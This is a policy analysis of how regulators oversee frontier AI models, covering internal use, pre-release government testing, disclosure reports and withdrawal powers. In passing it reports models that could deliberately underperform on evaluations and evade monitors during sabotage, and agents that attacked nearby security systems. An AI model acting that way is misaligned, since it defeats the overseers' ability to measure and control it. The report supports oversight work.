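Kwon and Casper found three weaknesses that let internal systems escape oversight: unclear scope, one-time checks of systems that keep changing, and regulators' lack of information. They examined the EU AI Act and its Code of Practice, SB 53, the RAISE Act and the federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (AIREA). Of these, only AIREA is still a proposal, a bill that Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in September 2025.

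The EU AI Act probably covers much internal use, because it applies to AI systems that a company puts into service, including for its own use. It exempts research and testing done before a system is put into service, and systems built and used solely for scientific research. Kwon and Casper argue that using a model to speed up commercial AI development does not qualify for the scientific research exemption.

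The Act's scope for general-purpose models refers only to placing them on the market. But under a recital, a model should count as placed on the market if its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. An internal coding agent with tools and access to company servers would normally meet this condition. However, nobody has tested this reading, and it assumes that the company uses the system in the EU, so a model used only in a San Francisco office might fall outside the Act's scope.

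The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so internal use alone does not trigger a transparency report. But a large developer must explain in its safety framework how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. It must also explain how it reviews its safeguards when it decides to release a model "or use it extensively internally".

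The statute does not define "extensively", which could refer to the number of users, the length of use or how far the company relies on the results. Kwon and Casper call this a critical ambiguity, but it affects only part of the law. The separate duty to send summaries of internal risk to the state does not include the word, so a company cannot avoid that duty by arguing that its use was not extensive. The RAISE Act has nearly identical wording, but it covers only models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in New York.

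AIREA would require developers of advanced systems to give the Department of Energy their code, training data and model weights on request, arguably even for a system used only in their own research. But the bill's ban on non-compliant deployment applies only when a system leaves the developer's custody, so it wouldn't apply to a company that refused the request but kept its model internal.

### Checking a system that keeps changing

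An internal system can change every day because no customers depend on it staying the same. Engineers may fine-tune it on the company's code, connect it to other models, or copy it and adapt each copy to a different task. A company can also come to rely on an experimental model so gradually that there is no single day a regulator could call deployment. Kwon and Casper give the example of a system that a company assesses in January and modifies daily throughout February. By March its capabilities may be quite different, even though the company considered each change too small to disclose.

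The EU Code deals with this better than a fixed calendar would. Signatories must test a model at trigger points they set themselves and update their report on it when its capabilities change materially. But the company decides what is material, so it could consider twenty small changes one at a time and never have to update the report.

California and New York set some deadlines and leave other timing to the company's judgement. Large developers must review their safety frameworks every year and publish any material change within 30 days. They also describe their own criteria for deciding when a modified model needs new disclosures. Between annual reviews, the periodic summary is the only scheduled information about internal use. AIREA would rely on annual updates to Congress and treats deployment as a single event, so it would poorly suit a system that employees adopt gradually.

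### What regulators can find out

After a release, regulators get evidence from users' complaints, researchers' tests and journalists' investigations, whether or not the company cooperates. Internal use produces no such evidence. Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem in which a regulator cannot demand information about a model's training compute and uses until it has established that the law applies, but needs that information to establish it. AIREA is the clearest example, because the Department of Energy could ask for a model's weights but would first have to know which company to ask.

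New York requires large developers to file a disclosure statement and renew it every two years, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026). The statement lists the company's names, its addresses and, if it is privately held, anyone who owns 5 per cent or more. Officials will therefore know which companies to regulate, but the statement contains nothing about the models in use. California has no equivalent register.

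In Europe, the full model report is due when a company places a model on the market. For a purely internal model, Kwon and Casper therefore expect the Commission to have little more than the company's high-level safety framework and any reports of serious incidents. This is hard to reconcile with their reading of the recital, because if internal use can count as placing a model on the market, the detailed report should be due as well. Until this is settled, companies have an incentive to prefer the reading that requires less of them. The Commission can demand documents, but that power helps only if it has some reason to use it.

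Parts of Kwon and Casper's January 2026 table summarising the four frameworks need correcting. The New York entries match an amendment that Governor Kathy Hochul did not sign until 27 March. The law is not yet in force, so no company has to send New York anything. The amendment also lets a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services add reporting requirements by regulation, which could fill some of the gaps in the table. The European Commission has had its enforcement powers since August.

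Their finding that California and New York have no independent verification still holds, but Illinois has since passed a law that requires independent audits (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). An auditor could compare a company's description of its internal use with its records, which officials who receive only a summary cannot do.

### Periodic summaries of internal risk

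The most regular source of information about internal use is a summary that large frontier developers must send to the state. California and New York define a large frontier developer as a company that has trained or started training a model above the compute threshold and that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

| State | Recipient | Schedule |
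|---|---|---|
| California, in force | Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies in writing |
| New York, from 1 January 2027 | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule that the office agrees to |
| Illinois, enacted in 2026 | Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule that the agency agrees to |

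The Illinois schedule comes from Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, and the bill text from the Illinois General Assembly identifies the agency. Kwon and Casper's table lists the summaries in the other two states as quarterly, but that is only the default. A developer in California can choose another reasonable schedule without the state's consent.

Each summary covers "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from internal use. The California and New York laws define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model acting in one of a few ways, such as carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or evading its developer's control. OpenAI would therefore have to include the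 behaviour that made it pause its long-horizon model only if its assessment connected that behaviour to harm on that scale. Neither state requires developers to provide the test results, methods or logs behind the assessment. Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but officials cannot independently check what they receive.

California's Office of Emergency Services can do little with the summaries developers send it. SB 53, as enacted, requires the office to review developers' incident reports, but not the summaries. The office may forward incident reports and employees' reports to the governor, the legislature or the federal government, but the law does not list the summaries among the documents it may forward. The summaries are exempt from public records requests, and the office's annual public report covers only incidents. SB 53 does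 not authorise the office to order further tests or suspend internal use. The attorney general can sue a developer that fails to send a summary, makes a misleading statement or breaks its own safety framework. The maximum penalty is a million dollars per violation, which equals 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company just above the law's revenue threshold.

New York's office will be able to do somewhat more. The final text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), allows the office to share summaries with other government bodies and requires it to consider sending them to the attorney general. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. But receiving the summaries still does not give the office the power to stop anything.

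The summaries can also be out of date when they arrive. Suppose a company files on 1 April and 1 July, and completes an assessment on 2 April. That assessment is 90 days old when the July summary reaches the state. If the tests behind it took place two weeks earlier, the evidence is 104 days old. The next summary is due on 1 October, so if the company sends nothing newer about the model before then, officials will still be relying on that evidence on 30 September, when it is 195 days old.

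A short period of internal use can fall entirely between two summaries. If employees start using a model on 2 April and the company releases it on 1 June, the model will have been public for 30 days when the July summary arrives, and officials will already have the public transparency report. The summaries are more useful for models that stay internal for many months, if the company keeps assessing them.

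### The case against regulating internal use

The California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet objected even to these limited summaries. They called the three-month schedule unnecessary and warned that criminals or foreign adversaries could obtain the information unless the state protected it well. *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, records both objections. It also shows that legislators had already dropped a requirement for companies to disclose their internal risk assessments to the public. The committee still considered the confidential summaries particularly important because the most serious risks "may emerge well before deployment".

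Trade secrets are a legitimate concern. A company may have spent heavily on its models and testing methods, and a leak could benefit competitors. Kwon and Casper reply that other industries protect secrets while allowing inspection. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has inspectors on site with access to live monitoring data, and drug companies submit trial protocols and results to the FDA before and during testing. AI regulators would need similarly secure facilities and enough experts to understand what they saw. Some risk would remain, because a detailed account of how a model got past a scanner would help an attacker as well as a reviewer judging the repair.

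The concern about burdening research is harder to dismiss. An engineer who uses a new model to write training code is also testing it, so a rule that covered every such trial could discourage harmless experiments. OpenAI's experience partly supports this objection. Its existing tests had missed failures that appeared only in limited internal use, and a rule barring employees from using the model until testing was complete might have delayed their discovery. But this is mainly an argument against requiring permission, because a company can report that it has started using a model without stopping the work. Anthropic, which supported SB 53, told the committee that the bill would formalise practices that it and many other developers already followed. In its August post on pacing model development, OpenAI acknowledged that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models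 become more capable.

Definitions remain a problem for any version of these rules. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) recounts that when Hochul signed the original RAISE Act, she criticised the bill as a whole for imposing broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amended law still does not define extensive internal use. Kwon and Casper suggest asking whether the company relies on a system's work, whether the system can reach sensitive infrastructure and whether it runs with reduced safeguards. These questions are sensible, but a regulator would largely have to trust the company's answers. A limit based on the total computing power used for inference would be easier to verify, but it could miss a dangerous model that a few people used sparingly and catch a harmless one that everybody used for routine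 tasks.

Some critics think the existing rules require too little. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that transparency alone is insufficient. Kwon and Casper discuss stronger options, including access to the underlying test data, fines scaled to revenue and a ban on external release until a company's internal use complies with the rules. The ban would give regulators influence over a company that wanted to sell its model soon, but much less over one that planned to keep the model for its own research. Regulators would also still have to discover the violation, perhaps from a whistleblower.

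A short confidential notice when substantial internal use begins would avoid most of the objections. It would not reveal how the model works, and research could continue while officials read it. Substantial use could be defined fairly crudely, such as by a fixed amount of inference compute, because officials would use the notice only to decide when to start asking questions. Under such a rule, a regulator might have known about OpenAI's long-horizon model in time to ask about the repairs before employees regained access to it.

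## Outside testing and the decision to release

Shortly before release, people outside the company often examine a model for the first time. Government institutes test it, selected customers try it, and the company has to publish or file documents about it. The model gets more scrutiny then than at any earlier stage, but the company still decides whether to release it.

The newest US arrangement for early government access is Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. Its provisions on frontier models address only one danger, a model's ability to break into computer systems.

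### How Executive Order 14409 works

The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave officials 60 days, until 1 August, to create a classified benchmark, or standard set of tests, for comparing models' cyber capabilities. The National Security Agency (NSA), which runs American electronic espionage and protects secret government networks, shares the task with the Treasury and CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency.

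The benchmark is meant to identify "covered frontier models". The order leaves it to the agencies to decide how capable a model has to be to count as one. After consulting the National Cyber Director and other officials, the director of the NSA decides whether to designate a model.

A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The developer and the government choose these partners together. The section states that nothing in it authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model.

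The 30 days are a maximum, so a developer that grants two days, or none, complies with the order. Designation also depends on the developer's cooperation, because the NSA cannot run its benchmark on an unreleased model unless the developer provides it. A company that expects an unwelcome result can choose not to request testing. The NSA can test the model as any customer could once it is public, but by then it is too late for early access to serve its purpose. A model that is poor at hacking but dangerous in biology would not be covered.

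However, early access can be useful even if nobody delays the release. The order directed the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse to find software vulnerabilities and coordinate their repair, and directed CISA to help organizations such as rural hospitals and community banks obtain defensive tools. If officials learn that a model can break into widely used software, defenders can start fixing the software before attackers get the model. The release then goes ahead on schedule and does less damage. This only works for flaws that somebody can repair in time, and no comparable repair exists for a model that helps people make biological weapons.

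### Ninety, thirty or fourteen days

A May draft of the order provided for 90 days of access, and some in the industry wanted 14. The main reason for a long period is that one round of testing may not be enough. Suppose testers need 13 days to set up and run their tests and two more to report the results. If the company then takes seven days to fix the problems and the testers take five to check the fixes, the whole process lasts 27 days.

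| Access before release to partners | First results (day 15) | Repairs checked (day 27) |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | One day too late | 13 days too late |
| 30 days | 15 days before release | 3 days before release |
| 90 days | 75 days before release | 63 days before release |

These durations are only illustrative, but they show that 30 days leaves little time to deal with anything unexpected. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, warns that the review may be too short to identify potential risks.

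The industry worries about delay, as it does with a licence to train, but here a competitor could avoid the delay by declining to take part. Defenders would also have to wait for a tool that could help them. Long reviews would soon overlap. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. On 22 September it launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 the same day (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). If each review took 90 days, officials would have had all four models under review at once for more than two months. A developer could reasonably ask whether the officials had enough staff to use that time well.

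### The framework nobody has published

The agencies met their deadline. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a White House official confirming that the framework was complete and that talks on next steps had begun, but it quotes no details of the tests. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026).

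Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* reports that the White House discussed the framework with OpenAI and Anthropic. It also cites a Politico report that the vetting would cover only the top products of US developers and exempt cheaper AI software. The best public evidence that the framework has been used is indirect. In September a senior official told Politico that US review came first for "every new frontier model that comes out". This suggests that reviews were taking place, but it does not show whether they followed the August framework, how long they took or what they found.

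Critics object that governments do not use secret tests to approve medicines or check car safety. Semafor's columnist accepts the point but thinks the critics expect too much of the framework. He says that nobody can yet certify a model as safe, and that the framework's real purpose is to give the government a head start on new capabilities, some of which it would want to keep private anyway.

Keeping the test questions secret makes sense, because a developer could train a model to pass them and an attacker could learn from them. But the White House could publish the names of the models reviewed and the length of each review without revealing the questions. Without that information, the public cannot tell whether a company skipped the process. The head start also gives the government its own interest in what the models can do. Three days after the order, Trump signed a memorandum that calls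 for making the most advanced models broadly available to national security staff. Officials who want to use a model's hacking ability may be less eager to see the developer remove it.

In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the director of the NSA helps set the standard for a covered frontier model and then decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. The order also contains no criteria for choosing trusted partners, even though these partners get powerful models before their competitors do. Liu proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, check the assessments, and that the standards institute NIST publish the criteria for partners. The research centres already have secure facilities and take no money from the developers.

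An extra assessor would take up some of the 30 days, as Liu acknowledges. It might still be worthwhile for reviewing the benchmark itself, which the centres could do before any particular model arrives. But better tests would not help if a developer doesn't participate. The Congressional Research Service lists this among the order's weaknesses, along with the risk that officials will define covered models too narrowly. It adds that the order provides no new money, and that collecting details of advanced models in federal systems could attract hackers.

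### Testing by CAISI and UK AISI

CAISI was testing models before the order. It made its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. The agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI date from 5 May 2026 and brought the total to five. Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI* reports that Microsoft announced a similar agreement with UK AISI.

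The agreements described in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* allow CAISI to test models before and after release, including in classified facilities, and allow experts from other parts of government to take part. Developers often supply versions with reduced or no safeguards so that testers can see what the model can do when it does not refuse. By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. The announcement did not name the models or give dates or results, so outsiders could not work out how long testers had before each release.

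The agency has since been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, though this reference keeps the older name, CAISI. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) reports that it has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. Members of Congress began asking in August why its reports on AI systems had stopped. Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear that the White House will soften findings to please the industry, while others think the closer connection could bring the agency more money and attention. CAISI's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

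Capability tests can start before a model is finished. Tests of safeguards are more sensitive to timing, because the tester needs the filters, refusals and monitoring that customers will encounter, and the company may still be changing these in the last days before release.

OpenAI said that it had fixed a problem with GPT-5.5's safeguards before launch, and that its own external testing campaigns had confirmed that the final version blocked all verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions). But *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (Transformer, 2026) reports that UK AISI could not properly run tests to verify the final configuration. The safeguards did change before release, as outside testing is meant to ensure, but the government testers never found out whether the change worked. Transformer concludes that the public had only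 OpenAI's word for it. That is a little harsh on the external testers, but OpenAI had arranged their campaigns and reported the results itself.

A simple remedy would be for the company to freeze its safeguards for a few days before release and let the testers repeat the attacks that had worked. The burden on the company would be small unless the repair failed, in which case it would have to repair the safeguards again and start another freeze. This is presumably why companies under pressure to launch don't promise a freeze.

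Agents also take longer to test than chatbots. Sayash Kapoor, who studies evaluations of agents, gave the Associated Press the example of an agent that books a flight. Earlier methods would check only whether the booking was correct, and would miss a serious mistake the agent made along the way. A tester has to examine every step to find it. If the agent works for many hours, the tester must either read a great deal or have another AI model do the reading and then check that model's judgement.

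### The request to test in America first

In September 2026 the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from UK AISI until the US government had tested them, according to a Politico report summarised in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). An official said the government wanted to secure American systems before developers shared the models with partners, and added that both companies were American.

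Anthropic appears to have complied with the request. It did not give UK AISI its model Mythos 5.1, which was available only to a group of US organisations. Anthropic said it was working with the government to widen access quickly. UK AISI acknowledged in a published letter that nobody outside the United States had the model. Kelly also links the request to the models launched on 22 September, and says Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month.

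The order of testing matters because testing takes time. Suppose a company plans to release a model in 30 days, the Americans need 20 days to test it and the British need 15. If they work in parallel, both finish by day 20, and the company has 10 days to respond. If the British have to wait for the Americans to finish, they finish on day 35. The company must then postpone the release or go ahead without the full results from the British, who use different methods and might notice something the Americans missed.

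Britain regained access in October. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that UK AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. Ministers had never confirmed that the institute had lost access to any model other than Mythos 5.1. Narayan was confident about future access, but said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

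NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* describes the earlier arrangement as requiring White House approval, whereas Politico called it a request. The executive order could not have given the government the power to require approval, since it expressly does not authorise any preclearance. But a company that sells to the government and depends on its goodwill may find a request hard to refuse. Earlier in the year, the government had blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to foreign nationals. The September request applied the same influence more narrowly, to who could test a model and when.

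### Access without authority

CAISI, UK AISI and the agencies acting under the order have no power to block a release. They can report their findings to the company and to their own governments, and may also be able to publish them if secrecy rules and their agreements allow it. The US government has restricted models after release, using powers the testers do not have.

The tests can still be useful. A company may want to know about a flaw before its customers do, and testers who can attack a model without restrictions might find one that its own staff missed. But when the company and the testers disagree, for example about whether a repair is finished or needs two more weeks, the company's view prevails. A tester that objects too often also risks losing access, although nobody has shown that this risk has influenced a result. Private evaluators are in a similar position. The Associated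 Press points out that AI companies can limit the access of the firms they invite and can do without their evaluations.

Under a voluntary White House accord of September 2026, six companies have agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December and aim to have a board committee review their compliance by the end of January (CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026)). The published commitments do not require the companies to get the auditor's approval before a release.

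Some bills would go further. AIREA, the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, comes closest to making evaluation a condition of release. The Congressional Research Service mentions two other proposals.

| Proposal | What it would do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (AIREA) | Ban deployment of advanced systems that do not comply with the federal evaluation programme | Bill introduced in the Senate in September 2025 |
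| Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act, H.R. 6356 | Require evaluation of certain AI models before deployment | Bill in the House; still proposed legislation in July 2026 |
| Great American Artificial Intelligence Act | Set rules on transparency, assessment and security testing of frontier models | Discussion draft in July 2026 |

The civil rights bill mainly covers discrimination in decisions about areas such as jobs and housing, so it would do little about a model that can attack computer networks. If any of the three proposals is unfinished when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors would have to reintroduce it in the next Congress.

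At present, testers who need another week run out of time. If the law made evaluation a condition of release, the company would have to wait for them to finish before taking that irreversible step. It would then have a reason to hand over the model early and answer questions quickly.

The objections are also serious. An agency with $10 million a year could become a bottleneck for the whole industry. Legislators would have to decide what counts as passing. A law that only requires developers to submit to testing is fairly easy to write, but they could still release a model that tests badly. To prevent that, the law would have to require that models be acceptably safe, and no standard for that exists yet. A reasonable first step would be a fixed testing period, after which the company could release the model unless officials gave specific reasons for a short extension. The FDA similarly has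 30 days to object to a drug's first human trial.

### Documents due at release

The laws in force mainly require disclosure. California's SB 53 requires a transparency report "before, or concurrently with" the deployment of a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of one. New York's RAISE Act will require much the same. Both require basic facts such as the model's release date and intended uses. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far outside evaluators were involved, though a developer that used none can comply by saying so.

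| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Law in force | Law from 1 January 2027 | Voluntary way to show compliance with the EU AI Act |
| Document | Transparency report | Transparency report | Safety and security report on the model |
| Main reader | The public | The public | European Commission |
| Due | Before or at deployment | Before or at deployment | Before the model goes on the market |
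| Minimum days before release | None | None | None |
| Must the company wait for a reply? | No | No | No |

The European report is the most detailed of the three, because the Commission can receive information that a company would not want to publish. But the Code sets no minimum number of days between submission and release, so a company could submit its report the evening before release, leaving officials one night to read it.

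In California and New York, a company can publish the report when it releases the model, which leaves readers no time to act on it beforehand. A scientist who finds a faulty test, for example, cannot get it repeated before customers start using the model. Companies may publish earlier, but they have commercial reasons not to reveal a new product's abilities to competitors.

How much this matters depends on the type of release. If the model runs on the company's own servers, a critic who finds a flaw in the report days after release can still press for a new filter or a restriction. The report comes too late to influence the decision to release, but it can help limit the harm. If the company publishes the weights, even criticism on the first day comes too late for either. A law could reasonably require the report to be published earlier in that case, but neither state's law does.

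The same rule is more useful when a model is released in stages. The report is due when the first small group of outsiders gets access, so everyone else has until the general release to read it and act.

### The staged release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI announced on 1 September 2026 that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cyber capability in its safety framework, the first of its models to do so. A model reaches this level if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on protected targets when given only a general goal.

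The evidence came from OpenAI's own assessments and included work led by security experts. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model got a perfect score on a benchmark for turning known vulnerabilities into attacks. OpenAI thought Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unreported flaws. In another assessment, it attacked a protected browser so that opening a single file let it run commands on the computer.

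OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks to strengthen its protections. On a set of jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also tested whether the models would attack nearby security systems instead of solving a very hard task, as its agents had done in the Hugging Face intrusion. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack them in 56 per cent of the tests, and Astra never did. The company concluded that its safeguards reduced the risk enough for release.

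OpenAI then limited who could use Astra and what they could use it for. The first users were organisations in its Daybreak programme, and paying ChatGPT customers and outside developers were to follow "in the coming days" (Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026)). At first, only a small group of testers could use it for advanced cybersecurity work, with wider access for defenders to come later. This second limit probably matters more, because the general public never received the unrestricted model. But it depends on the safeguards, so someone who found a reliable jailbreak could get round it.

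Outsiders had little notice. OpenAI announced the Critical designation two days before the first release and published the full system card on the day of that release.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 1 September | Announced the Critical designation and said that release was coming soon |
| 3 September | Released Astra to the first organisations and published the system card |
| 9 September | Clarified how it had tested alignment and expanded on the limits of the results |
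| 22 September | Corrected Astra's scores on health evaluations after finding a faulty configuration |
| 29 September | Added information about "dots", always-on agents powered by Astra |

The system card contained findings that a reader might have wanted to discuss before release. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with it, reports that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. When OpenAI told it to in tests, Astra could deliberately perform badly on an evaluation without being caught, and could sometimes evade its monitors while carrying out sabotage. Other tests suggested that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety rules. But OpenAI was relying on monitoring as one of its layers of protection, and its post two days earlier had presented that monitoring as a safeguard without mentioning that Astra was harder to monitor.

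Publishing a system card earlier might allow some corrections to reach readers before the model is released. The change log in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) records that on 9 September the company clarified how the test based on the Hugging Face intrusion related to Astra's training, and added a warning that the absence of observed failures did not establish that the model was reliable in other settings. These changes affect how much weight readers should give to the finding that Astra never attacked the surrounding systems. If OpenAI had published the card 14 days before release and revised it equally quickly, readers would have had the warning eight days before release. The corrected health scores, which took 19 days, would still have arrived five days after release.

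Government access under the executive order could in principle have started earlier. A full 30 days of access before the first release on 3 September would have begun on 4 August, just after the framework was finished. But OpenAI was strengthening the safeguards during August, so officials testing them in the first week would have seen protections that were about to change, and would have needed access again near the end of the month.

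OpenAI kept Astra on its own servers, so it could still correct the release. But ordinary customers probably got access too soon after the first organisations for outsiders to learn much. A longer first stage would help if some of the early users were assigned to look for problems and could report them to a regulator as well as to OpenAI.

### Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra

By contrast, OpenAI withheld the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Mowshowitz's headline was "Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned". Weeks earlier, OpenAI had called the original Astra its most aligned model to date. A good result for one version is therefore weak evidence about the next, even when their names are similar.

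The decision suggests that a company can put safety ahead of a launch without a regulator ordering it to. It was costly in a competitive market, and it kept the public from using a model that OpenAI itself did not trust. But OpenAI can reverse the decision without any outside body agreeing that a later version has improved enough.

Withholding a model also reduces what outsiders learn about it, because release triggers the state and European reports. A company must therefore publish more about a model it considers safe enough to release than about one it considers too dangerous. Employees may keep using the withheld model, and in California the confidential summaries of internal risk might cover it.

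Legislators could require a company to send the regulator a short notice whenever it cancels or postpones a release for safety reasons. The company would report what the tests had found and whether employees were still using the model. A company might avoid this duty by giving a commercial reason for the delay or by never announcing a release date. A duty triggered by the test result would be harder to avoid, because it would apply whatever the company decided about the launch.

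## Powers to restrict, withdraw or shut down a model after release

Regulators have more authority once a model is on sale. The European Commission can require a company to withdraw a model from the European market, and in June 2026 the US government used export controls to cut off access to two of Anthropic's models. The effect of such an order depends on where the model is running by then and what its users or agents have already done.

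### What a shutdown can undo

A company that has kept a model on its own servers can still restrict or suspend it after release, or move all users back to an earlier version. But even after a shutdown, users keep what they have already obtained from the model, such as working attack code.

The developer has less control over a model that runs on a partner's servers, because it relies on the partner to shut it down. Once the weights are public, the developer can only remove its own download page and ask hosting sites to remove theirs. Few businesses would build products on a model after it was banned, but a ban wouldn't stop an attacker who had already saved a copy.

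Shutting down a model also does not undo what an agent running on it has already done. The company can revoke the passwords the agent was using, and victims can restore damaged files from backups, but a program the agent installed on another machine may keep running without the model.

### The European Commission's procedure

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, mainly through its AI Office. An investigation can start with a complaint from a company that builds on the model, or with a "qualified alert" about a particular model from the Commission's panel of independent scientists. Before using most of its powers, the AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the provider to try to settle the matter.

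| Power | What must happen first | Time the Act sets |
|---|---|---|
| Request documents or information (Article 91) | Officials state the legal basis and purpose of the request | The request sets its own deadline |
| Evaluate the model (Article 92) | Officials consult the member states' AI Board, and either lack enough information or are investigating a systemic risk | None |
| Require measures to reduce a systemic risk (Article 93) | An evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" | Normally at least 10 working days for the provider to respond |
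| Restrict, withdraw or recall the model (Article 93) | The Commission considers the measure necessary and appropriate | Normally at least 10 working days for the provider to respond |
| Impose a fine (Article 101) | The Commission sends preliminary findings and hears the provider | None |

Commission officials can appoint outside experts to evaluate a model and can demand access to it, including its source code. A restriction could limit the model to certain customers. Withdrawal stops further supply, while a recall also aims to disable or retrieve what customers already have. If the model's weights have been published, the Commission could order a recall, but the provider could not carry it out.

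The Act sets so few deadlines that the length of a case depends mostly on the officials and the provider. In an illustrative case, the provider gets 14 days to answer a request, the evaluation takes 21 days and officials need seven to write up their concerns. The provider then has 10 working days, or two weeks, to respond, and the Commission takes another week to decide, for a total of 63 days. A dispute about access to the model could easily add weeks.

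In an emergency, the Commission could move faster. Article 93 expressly requires an evaluation before the Commission orders measures to reduce a systemic risk, but not before it restricts or withdraws a model. The Commission can also postpone the hearing if the matter is too urgent to wait, so it might act within days if it already had good evidence. But it would have to defend the decision in the EU's courts, and it would have less evidence to present if it had skipped the evaluation. The Commission therefore has a good reason to request information early, even about a model that has not yet caused alarm.

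The Commission cannot switch off a company's servers. If a provider ignores a required measure, the Commission can fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, the maximum is €1.2 billion. Imposing it requires a further procedure, so a company willing to risk the fine could keep the model running in the meantime. Most companies probably wouldn't, because they also want to sell their next model in Europe.

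A provider can instead offer commitments during the dialogue, and the Commission can make them binding. This may be the quickest way to limit a dangerous feature, since the company knows its systems and can start at once. But the Commission's powers have gaps. Providers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply with the Act. A model withdrawn from the European market also stays available elsewhere, including to someone who wants to attack a European hospital.

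### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The US government acted against Claude Fable 5 without needing a new AI law. Anthropic released the model widely in the second week of June 2026. Fable 5 was a limited version of Mythos 5, which the company offered to very few customers because of fears about cyberattacks. On 12 June, Anthropic took both models offline to comply with an export control order. Associated Press' *Anthropic Said Friday it Took Its Latest AI Models Offline* (2026) called the order the government's most significant step so far to restrict access to the most advanced models.

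Anthropic said the government had suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by "any foreign national", inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees, according to a statement quoted in NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Says US Limits Foreign Access To Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). The order did not require a complete shutdown, but Anthropic disabled both models for everybody, presumably because it could not quickly check each user's nationality. Its other Claude models stayed available.

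Anthropic said in its statement that the government had cited "national security authorities", but the company did not name a statute. Under US export rules, giving a foreigner access to controlled technology can count as an export even within the United States, which may be why the order covered employees in American offices.

The reason for the order is less clear. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department reviewed national security concerns. *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) notes that the department never explained the controls, which came after the Pentagon flagged Anthropic as a supply chain risk. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether officials had found a specific danger in Fable 5, were worried about the company, or both.

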